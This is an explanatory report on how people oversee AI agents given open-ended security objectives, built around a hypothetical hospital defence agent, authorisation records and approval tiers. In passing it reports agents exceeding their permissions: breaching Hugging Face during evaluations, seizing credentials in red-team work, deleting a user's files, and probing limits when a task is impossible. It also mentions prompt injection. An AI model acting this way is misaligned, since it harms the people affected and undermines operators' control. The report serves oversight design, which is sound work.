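# Human monitoring of AI agents with open-ended objectives in security settings

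## What are these agents, and where do they work?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do about it, but an agent's text can be a command that software carries out on a real server or in a real mailbox.

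Companies and governments now use agents in security-relevant settings, meaning work in which an agent's action can breach, defend or disable systems, or affect public safety or the use of force. Some of these agents get a specified task, with steps, targets and a test of completion fixed in advance. Others get an open-ended objective, a broad aim for which the agent chooses the subgoals, the methods and often the stopping point. Ordinary software executes its instructions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) that an organisation running an agent also has to trust the agent's judgment.

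### How an agent works

An agent runs a model in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and outputs a request for a tool, such as a program that lists the software on a server. The agent runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action. The loop continues until the model's output marks the goal as met, the run reaches a preset limit or a person stops it.

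The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, and any action the model requests has to pass through it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes any such system by four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment it acts in, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Separating these parts helps avoid the common mistake of treating "more agentic" as a single scale, since a weak model may have far more authority to act than a strong one.

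A hypothetical hospital's security team runs an agent on its network. In version A, the team tells the agent to install a specific patch on three servers tonight. The agent checks which software the first server runs, installs the patch, restarts the service, reads the new version number and moves on to the next server. It finishes after the third server, and anybody can check the version numbers in the morning.

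In version B, the team tells the agent to keep intruders out of the network for three months. At three o'clock one morning, a radiologist's account logs in from another country. The agent has to work out its own options, which include checking whether she is travelling, locking her account, disconnecting her workstation from the network, or just continuing to watch. If the workstation also controls a scanner, disconnecting it delays a patient. The agent also cannot directly observe whether it has kept intruders out, because a quiet night may mean that the defence works or that the intruder is careful.

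The agent in version B would run intermittently over the three months. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the company that develops Claude, describes agents that sleep most of the time and wake when an event arrives or a timer goes off. The agent does a piece of work, saves notes on what happened and goes back to sleep, repeating this cycle indefinitely. The harness needs five parts: an inbox for events, timers, a memory, permissions, and an outbox through which the work reaches the user. Each run may be short, but the permissions last from one run to the next. Zhu and Cai treat lasting authority as a different risk from lasting memory, because an agent that can keep changing live systems may encounter new policies, outdated assumptions or people nobody considered at the start. For example, in the hospital's ninth week the radiologist may have a new job, and the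 agent may still have permission to lock her out.

### The people around it

The developer trains the model. The operator, here the hospital, deploys the agent and sets its goal. One organisation can be both, as when an AI company tests its own model. A human monitor watches the agent at work. In the hospital, this might be the night-shift analyst, who probably had no say in the goal.

Outside evaluators test a model or review a developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, does this for several developers. When METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with access to the raw reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

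Affected third parties, such as the hospital's patients, bear the consequences of an agent's actions without having deployed it or agreed to it. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish them from the delegating user and argue that they need their own ways to learn what happened, contest it and get a remedy.

The standard terms for how closely a monitor controls an agent come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty set out three levels in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and they apply to AI agents with little change. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the agent locks an account only after an analyst clicks "yes". With a human on the loop, the agent acts unless a person who is watching intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or stands ready to stop it, and the analyst learns about the locked account afterward. One agent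 can work at all three levels on the same night. For example, it may be free to read logs but have to ask before it disconnects a machine.

In practice, people let an agent run without manual approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the rate was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems partly right, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive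 (17%). These interruptions look more like steering the agent than catching dangerous actions.

About 73% of the actions taken by agents that customers built on Anthropic's API appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser standard than requiring approval before each action. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex tasks such as finding unknown security flaws. These figures are estimates because Claude classified each action from that action alone. About half of the actions were in software engineering.

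### Four security-relevant settings

The hospital's agent defends its network. Large organisations do this work in a security operations centre, where analysts sort through alerts and decide which ones point to an attack. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October on a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint. According to the survey, security teams that use or pilot agents have them rank alerts, monitor suspicious traffic and block IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet.

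In authorised security testing, the owner of a system lets somebody attack it to find its weaknesses. AI companies also run cyber evaluations to learn how well their own models can hack. These usually take place inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. Anthropic found one cluster of red-team work (practice attacks) in which agents sought higher access rights and took credentials. This cluster averaged 8.3 out of 10 for autonomy, the highest score among the examples the company published. Anthropic believed that many of the riskiest-looking actions in its data were evaluations, but could not tell from the traffic which ones were simulated. A monitor who sees only an agent's actions may have the same trouble telling a test from a real attack.

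Intelligence analysts search large amounts of material for the little that matters, and an agent can both summarise the material and choose what to fetch next. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to break into organisations and then sort the stolen data by its intelligence value.

There is less public evidence on agents in military operations. *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a June 2025 policy brief from the Belfer Center, described agents as only "on the cusp" of integration into defence. One known example involves planning rather than weapons. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into campaign planning and wargaming for US commands in the Pacific and Europe.

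In all these kinds of work, the agent holds powerful credentials because it needs them to do its job. A defensive agent, for example, must be able to lock accounts and isolate machines, and an intruder who gained control of it would have the same rights. The Belfer Center brief warns that a compromised agent could endanger physical infrastructure and public systems as well as data.

An agent that defends a network or sifts intelligence also usually has opponents who try to mislead it, whereas a coding agent may run into bad information by accident. A security agent learns about its surroundings by reading, and its opponents write some of what it reads. An intruder can leave false entries in a log. An attacker can also put text in an email or web page that the model may follow as though its operator had written it, a technique called prompt injection.

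Errors by these agents can affect people outside the organisation. Wrongly blocking a network address can cut off a supplier, a security test can affect someone else's server, and a mistaken judgment about a person or place can lead to an arrest or a military strike.

Secrecy makes all of this hard for outsiders to check. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. This was commercial secrecy toward an evaluator the company had invited in. An intelligence agency or an army has stronger reasons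 to keep reviewers out, as does a hospital that doesn't want to reveal its defences.

### How long agents work unattended

Most stretches of unattended work are short. In Anthropic's data, a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed much more than the median. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then later fell somewhat. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used separate data on Claude Code and found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

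Those figures describe coding, and Anthropic's come from the start of 2026. By September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures running time, not research achieved. Running time is still the relevant measure for supervision, because a researcher who spent all day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of their work.

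METR publishes a "time horizon" for models, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In METR's original paper, from March 2025, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and among more recent models it has doubled closer to every four months. Zhu and Cai accept the time horizon as evidence of capability but object to using it as a measure of how long an agent can safely work unattended. The tasks are comparatively clean, many deployments need a success rate far above 50%, and the hours measure how long a person would work on the task, not how long the agent would.

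Their calculation of repeated success is discouraging for version B. If an agent handles each alert correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it handles k alerts in a row correctly with probability p^k. At 99% per alert, the chance of handling 100 alerts without a mistake is about 37% (0.99^100). Real errors are probably not independent, and in network defence that may be worse, because an intruder who finds one blind spot can keep using it.

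Success also varies a great deal with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures in November showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed about three quarters of the time at complex code for running models. METR's update of the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Version A is close to the work that agents do well. Version B includes some routine watching, but its important decisions are judgment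 calls, and nobody can score most of them on the night they are made.

### How widely security teams use them

Programmers took up agents early and in large numbers. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Security teams have been slower. Palmer writes that in the Flashpoint survey, 25% of teams were actively using agents for defence, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans to adopt them.

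In a second survey, from Dropzone AI, 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their security operations centres, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The gap between 25% and 39% may come mostly from how the questions were worded, since "AI in production" includes tools that are not agents. Dropzone also sells AI to these teams, so its figure deserves more caution. The two surveys suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of the teams surveyed had given AI a working role in defence by late 2026, but there is no good public count of how many had given an agent an aim as broad as version B.

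The pressure to do so is clear from the same survey, in which 55% of security alerts went uninvestigated and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every one. An agent that picks its own leads could work through that backlog while analysts are asleep. Flashpoint's evidence suggests that teams hold back partly because they doubt the agent's decisions. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". Teams also worry about data leaks, audit, regulation and cost.

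## How does oversight of an open-ended objective differ from oversight of a specified task?

An agent's autonomy is different from the breadth of its goal, though the two are easy to confuse. The hospital could run versions A and B of its agent on the same model and leave both unattended overnight, but they would still need different supervision because version B's goal leaves much more for the agent to work out.

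### Four dimensions of an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the power to change the environment. It depends on both the agent's abilities and the kind of environment it works in, so slight power over physical objects scores the same as moderate power exercised through people. Goal complexity rises with the number of steps and subgoals, and with how much they compete. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

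Their levels of autonomy adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" is whoever the system acts for.

| Level | What the system does alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
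| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5 Full | All tasks | Has no oversight or control |

The efficacy scale fits network defence poorly. Its categories cover simulations, environments the agent can affect only through people, and physical spaces. None of these describes an agent that disconnects a workstation, because it acts directly on a live system but not physically. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do expect others to adjust the weights for particular uses.

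In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) start from the user instead and name each of their five levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an "operator", meaning the person who directs the work, not the organisation that deploys the agent. On the night of the radiologist's login, the analyst would run the investigation and the agent would look things up on request. At level 2 the analyst is a collaborator who divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any point.

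At level 3, the agent leads and the analyst acts as a consultant, who might tell it that half the radiology department is at a conference abroad. The analyst can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. At level 4, the analyst is an approver and hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action, such as cutting off the workstation. At level 5, the analyst is an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

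*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, also uses these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the role names can make the person's job sound as if it gets easier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that formal accounts of the user's changing role leave out what each role demands. An approver still has to judge every request as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee the side effects.

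### Autonomy and openness vary separately

Feng and colleagues give their example agent the same fairly open request at every level of autonomy: help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the lowest, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the highest, the agent chooses its own research questions, downloads and analyses data, and delivers a finished report.

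Conversely, an agent with a very narrow goal can have high autonomy. They describe one that has access only to a calculator but runs in the background all day, doing large numbers of sums with nobody watching.

An agent's autonomy can vary separately from the breadth of its goal. The hospital team can let version A carry out its specified task unsupervised. It can also give version B a broad aim but require an analyst to approve every block and every locked account, which leaves the agent almost no freedom to act on that aim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of real systems show the same separation between autonomy and goal complexity. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets a 2 for goal complexity and Claude gets a 4.

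Goal complexity is not quite the same as openness, though. Goal complexity describes what an agent is able to pursue, while openness describes the assignment. A very capable agent may be given a narrow task, such as patching three servers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, comes closer to openness with an axis called granularity, which is whether a request sets fine-grained or coarse-grained objectives. The framework lists autonomy as a separate axis.

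In practice, a broad objective still leads to more autonomy, because a team that starts by approving every action will want to stop fairly soon. If the agent in version B took 200 actions a night, analysts would have to approve 18,000 actions over 90 days.

### The two hospital versions, line by line

| | Version A: patch three servers tonight | Version B: keep intruders out for three months |
|---|---|---|
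| Can anyone check success? | Yes, by reading three version numbers | Only partly: finding an intruder shows failure, but finding none does not show success |
| Can the team list the actions in advance? | Yes, about a dozen | It can list the permitted kinds of action, but not the order or the occasions |
| Is there a natural end? | Yes, after the third server | No, only a date on which the assignment runs out |
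| Who interprets the goal? | The team, when it writes the instruction | The agent, every time something happens |
| What counts as a deviation? | Any step outside the instruction | An action that does not serve the aim, or serves it at a cost the hospital would refuse |

The harder the agent's work is to check, the more the hospital has to trust the agent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that when anyone can easily verify the result, as with a mathematical proof, the person delegating hardly needs to trust whoever does the work. When verification is hard, as with open-ended research, they say the choice is between a highly trusted delegate and expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Version A is easy to check, though not as easy as a proof, because three correct version numbers prove that the agent installed the patch but not that the pharmacy's software still runs on top of it.

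The number of possible actions grows quickly too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder as the path to the exit gets longer and as each junction offers more choices. Version A has four steps on each of three servers, so 12 steps in a known order. If the agent in version B can choose among ten kinds of action at each step, there are 10^12 (a trillion) possible sequences of the same length, too many for anyone to review beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that this range of actions is intended, since people want agents for their flexibility, and they conclude that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

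It is easy to overlook who interprets the goal. The hospital's managers might disagree about whether it is an intrusion when a supplier logs in at midnight to service a scanner, or when a radiologist lends her password to a junior colleague who is covering for her. In version B, the agent decides what counts as an intrusion when it acts. Tomašev and colleagues would call this a subjective task, because success is partly a matter of preference, and they expect such tasks to need a person to keep supplying the missing values through repeated feedback.

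### What the monitor has to judge

Suppose the log shows that the agent locked a radiologist's account at 3:04 a.m. In version A, the analyst can judge this action from the instruction alone. The instruction covers three servers and no accounts, so the agent has gone outside its assignment and the analyst should stop it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly describe the oversight of simple goals as a test of whether the output corresponds to the instruction.

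In version B, the same line in the log could record the right action. To find out, the analyst has to reconstruct the reasoning that connects the action to the goal. Planning systems often work in three layers, from a broad goal to subgoals to individual actions. The instruction for version A already specifies the actions. In version B, the hospital specifies only the goal, the agent chooses the subgoals and actions, and the log mostly shows the actions.

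So the analyst has to judge the agent's subgoal, its method and its side effects. The agent may have begun treating every foreign login as a break-in, which can keep intruders out but is a bad policy for a hospital whose staff travel. Ending the session might have worked as well as locking the account. The side effects may not appear in the security system at all. If the radiologist was reading an urgent scan from her hotel, the emergency department will notice the disruption before the analyst does.

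Some problems show only over weeks. In week one, the agent might lock accounts only after a confirmed password theft, in week four after any login from abroad, and in week nine after any login at an unusual hour. Each change is small enough that the agent's conduct looks normal compared with the week before. An analyst who compares week nine's conduct with week one's, or with the assignment's purpose, will see that the agent has taken on the power to decide when doctors may work.

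An agent can also fail by doing nothing. If its task is to patch servers, anyone can find a server it left unpatched. But an agent with an open-ended objective can never look at part of the network and still produce a log with no bad actions in it. Checking actions one at a time will never reveal this, so somebody has to check separately what the agent has been ignoring.

The agent's choice of what to examine also affects its supervisors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that an agent that seeks out information on its own gains some decision-making authority, because its choice of sources determines what information the commander can reason from. The hospital's analyst is in the same position as the commander if the only account of the night comes from the agent.

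Oversight of a broad aim also depends on the agent's judgment about when to ask. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem at their fourth level. An operator can tell an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research to describe the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current models comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. When agents delegate work down a chain, a slight misreading of the aim can pass from each agent to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can notice when a permitted request is still ambiguous enough to take to a person. Until agents do that reliably, the monitor has to look at cases the agent did not raise.

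### The comparison with mission command

Armies have long given people an aim and left the method to them. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics", which Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The commander sets a goal, provides resources and a time frame, and lets subordinate commanders plan the rest. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army and get as far into enemy country as he could, but expressly declined to give him a campaign plan.

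Version B is much like an order of this kind. A commander's intent states the purpose of the operation as well as the result, and the hospital could do the same. "Keep intruders out so that patients get safe and timely care" gives an agent a reason to leave a scanner connected, which "keep intruders out" does not. The commander's job also continues after the order is given. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes the conditions as the situation develops. A hospital that states its aim in week one and never returns to it has exercised command but not control.

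It is harder to determine whether an agent can be the subordinate in mission command. The Army's manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In a 2020 paper, the security scholar Robert Bunker considered whether these could apply to armed robots. He argued that mission command was written with only humans in mind, and that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", as quoted in a summary by the Association of the United States Army. He concluded that competence and risk acceptance could apply to machines but mutual trust could not, and he answered "yes and no" for the other four.

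*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It changes all four doubtful answers to yes, though it adds that the machine's understanding is only a working model of the mission and that its initiative has to stay within bounds. The answer on mutual trust remains no, because the commander may have confidence in the machine but the machine cannot trust the commander.

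Hepworth and colleagues argue for this partly through a story about a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle tries to report back, but its message fails to get through and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the soldier reaches surgery. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, but the vehicle also exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it, and the detour turns out well because they wrote the story that way. A real vehicle could misjudge the detour while out of contact.

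The Prussian doctrine of *Auftragstaktik* expected officers to act on what they saw, even against earlier orders. An army can accept this because of what it knows about the officer. According to the manual, trust grows slowly out of shared training, shared hardship and seeing someone's values in action, and commanders give more authority to people who have already shown sound judgement. Subordinates also answer to the commander for how they use that authority, while the commander stays responsible for what they do.

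An agent could build up a record of good decisions, but that record may no longer apply after an update. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, since new tools, a new memory or a new model can change its profile considerably. The hospital may then have a new agent with the old one's credentials. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so only the people above it can be held accountable for what it did.

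The manual tells commanders to weigh the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and the unit's training, trust and shared understanding before deciding how much freedom to give. A newly installed agent in a hospital would get very little freedom by those criteria. Mission command is a good guide to writing a broad aim, but it gives little reason to trust an agent to carry it out.

### Do permissions matter more than the goal?

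A sceptic could accept all this and still think that the wording of the goal is a distraction from the agent's permissions. If an agent is told to get the best score on a test by any means, even that very narrow task can lead it to any system it can reach. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026 were working on narrow evaluation tasks. An agent with a broad aim does little direct damage if it can only read. In a related comparison, Zhu and Cai say that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures and physical interlocks may deserve more trust than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted credentials and network access. On this view, the hospital should spend its effort on permissions and let people word goals as they please.

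Permissions that the agent can't bypass do limit the damage it can cause, even while the analyst is looking at something else. But a task that sets a fixed test and lets the agent choose its method is only partly specified, and the choice of method needs the same supervision as version B.

Permissions also depend on the goal. For version A, the hospital can issue credentials that cover only three servers and expire in the morning. For version B, the agent needs power over nearly every account and machine because nobody knows which ones an intruder will use, so the hospital loses most of the protection that narrow permissions would have given it.

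Even well-chosen permissions mostly apply to one action at a time. An agent with permission to lock a suspicious account could lock forty in a morning and close the radiology department. The team can limit the number of locks or require approval after the fifth, but only if it anticipates the problem. To recognise a problem nobody anticipated, the analyst needs a clear statement of what the hospital wanted. The hospital therefore needs both well-chosen permissions and a clearly stated goal, and tight permissions make the most difference when the goal is vague.

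### The argument over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as people cede more control to a system. They collected claims about agents from research, product marketing and industry surveys, sorted them by the values involved, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each value. For example, inaccuracy produces wrong answers at low autonomy, wrong choices of tool in an agent that calls tools, and errors that build on each other when the agent takes many steps. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some of the control. The paper doesn't measure how steeply risk rises with autonomy or whether the benefits outweigh the added risk in a particular job.

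Whether "fully autonomous" agents already exist depends on the definition. In one table, Mitchell and colleagues apply the term to a model that creates and runs new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Elsewhere they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a working sandbox. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the term for systems with no oversight or control, while Feng and colleagues' definition lets an observer switch the agent off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under one of the stricter definitions.

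Researchers disagree less about whether to build fully autonomous agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its goals are robustly aligned with people's and its capabilities are significantly limited. Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Their two exceptions are closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and work so complicated that a person who stepped in would introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided.

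The main counterargument is about speed. The Army's manual says that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires, even when the subordinates are human. Hepworth and colleagues go further, arguing that if a person has to approve each action, the force loses the speed it bought the machine for, and the enemy can jam the constant radio link that such control needs. They conclude that humans should move from controlling machines to commanding them. The hospital has a similar problem, since an intruder who gets in at three in the morning may have copied the patient records before anyone wakes up.

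Still, neither work measures how much delay approval adds, or how often the faster decision was also the right one. An action that a person is too slow to approve beforehand may also be reversible afterward. Tomašev and colleagues would set stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones. The hospital could let the agent lock an account for fifteen minutes and wake the analyst, but still require a person's approval for anything that touches a scanner. This would meet much of the need for speed while keeping the system semi-autonomous, as Mitchell and colleagues prefer.

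Mitchell and Ghosh raise a more awkward problem for that arrangement in their own later paper with Passi. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight depends on, so a person can keep the formal power to decide but gradually stop using it. They want developers to build in moments that make the overseer stop and think, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills up. They don't conclude that people should hand over control. At the hospital, the person who reviews locked accounts should therefore sometimes investigate a login without the agent's help.

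## What has to be decided before the agent starts?

Before version B starts, the hospital has to decide what its agent may do at three in the morning, when few people are available to ask. It can put these decisions in an authorisation record, a signed document that states what the agent may do, for how long and who is responsible. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and proposes such a record for tests of AI hacking ability. The same items suit a defensive agent. The paper offers hypotheses and a plan for testing them but no results, so the proposal is supported only by argument and by the incidents that occurred without such a record.

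### Writing the authorisation record

The objective should include what the agent must not do to achieve it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules. It gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case from August, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. Its user had not approved these actions, and few people would think to forbid them.

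A list of permitted targets is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any system the team forgets to list stays off limits. The hospital still needs some explicit prohibitions, since a permitted laptop may turn out to control a scanner.

The agent also needs its own credentials, separate from any employee's, so that the logs show who acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want credentials to expire when the job is done. They illustrate the risk with a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. Its organisation reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Version B runs for 90 days, so if the hospital reviewed access only in week one, it would have much the same problem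 by week nine.

A budget limits how much the agent can do before somebody checks on it again. Raftari would include computing time and the number of agents running in parallel, because a bigger budget also gives an agent more chances to find a way around its limits.

The operator has to decide when the agent must ask a person for approval. CNAS warns that agents may misjudge when to ask, and cites one that deleted all the files on a user's drive after misunderstanding an instruction. CNAS also considers oversight an illusion if an agent takes 50 actions and presents only 3 for approval.

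The stopping conditions should cover failure as well as danger. Raftari argues that an agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to give up, such as reporting that it is blocked, because otherwise it will keep searching and may start probing its boundaries. The hospital's agent needs this option too, since nobody can guarantee that every intruder will be kept out. Raftari also suggests setting two risk thresholds in advance. The system pauses for review at the lower one and stops all related runs at the higher one.

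Finally, each duty needs a named owner. A name on a form achieves little if that person cannot see what the agent is doing, or has no time or working means to stop it. The hospital's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for version B |
|---|---|
| Objective | Keep intruders out so that patients get safe and timely care. If these conflict, leave clinical systems running and call a person. |
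| Agent | The exact model, version and harness. Any change suspends the record until the security lead has tested the new version. |
| Permitted targets | Staff accounts, office laptops and the mail system. Logs of all hospital systems, read-only. |
| Forbidden targets | Scanners, infusion pumps and the computers that control them; ward networks; suppliers' systems; the agent's own permissions and logs. |
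| Credentials | The agent's own identity, renewed weekly. A separate credential for each lock or isolation, which expires after that action. |
| Permitted actions | Read logs, lock an account for 15 minutes, isolate an office laptop for 30 minutes. Anything else is a recommendation to a person. |
| Duration and budget | 90 days, with a review every week. At most 300 actions a night, and five locks or isolations per shift. |
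| Ask a person | Before a sixth lock or isolation, before any repeat on the same person, and whenever a target's role is unclear. |
| Stop | On any attempt to reach a forbidden target, on loss of logging, after three failed attempts at the same action, or when an owner orders it. |
| Owners | Chief information officer: the objective. Network manager: the permissions. Security lead: testing and stop authority. Night analyst: alerts and stop authority. Incident lead: evidence and notifying those affected. |

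The numbers are guesses, and the weekly review should correct them. If the agent reaches five locks every night, either the hospital is under attack or the agent has started treating ordinary logins as break-ins.

### Enforcing the scope outside the agent

The scope is the set of systems and data the agent is authorized to access and the actions it is authorized to take. If the scope exists only as text in the agent's instructions, it works only as long as the model interprets it correctly and follows it. The model may misjudge which systems the text covers, or follow instructions that an intruder planted in an email. The text may also be false, for example if it says the agent has no internet access when the connection is still open.

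The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a patching agent with permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An instruction to only install patches might have helped, but removing the agent's access to the logs would have prevented it from changing them.

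Raftari writes the check that should precede each action *a* as a product:

Allow(a) = 1[a is a permitted action] × 1[its target is on the permitted list] × 1[its risk is below the threshold] × 1[the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a single false statement makes the product 0 and blocks the action. Suppose the agent tries to isolate a workstation that controls a scanner. Isolation is a permitted action and the authorisation is valid, but the workstation is not on the list, so the action is blocked regardless of the agent's reasons.

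This check has to run somewhere the agent cannot change. Raftari would enforce network rules outside the machines the agent runs on, and keep the logs and stop controls on infrastructure the agent cannot reach. The system should also repeat the check at every request. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that was right then but no longer is.

Technical limits have gaps too, because a firewall can identify an office laptop but not that a doctor is using it to run an emergency clinic. The limits depend on an accurate list of the hospital's machines, which many hospitals won't have. Only the written objective and a person's judgment protect whatever the list misses.

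### Which actions need approval?

Requiring approval for everything would overwhelm the night analyst with requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. For the hospital, the two most useful questions are whether it can undo an action and how many people the action would affect.

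| Action | Can the hospital undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | None |
| Isolate one office laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | In advance, under set conditions; the analyst gets an alert |
| Isolate a shared server | Partly; staff may lose unsaved work | A department | The analyst, before it happens |
| Shut down a ward's network | The connection, but not the delays to care | Patients and staff | The security lead and a senior clinician; a person carries it out |
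| Delete security logs | No | Anyone who investigates later | The agent has no permission |

An action can be easy to reverse even when its consequences are not. A technician can reconnect a ward in a minute, but cannot undo an hour's delay in a patient's blood results. The hospital should therefore ask whether it can reverse the consequences, and answering that usually requires someone who knows the ward.

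The tiers also need the record's cap of five locks or isolations per shift. Without it, the agent could nearly shut down a ward by locking or isolating laptops one at a time.

### The cost of waiting

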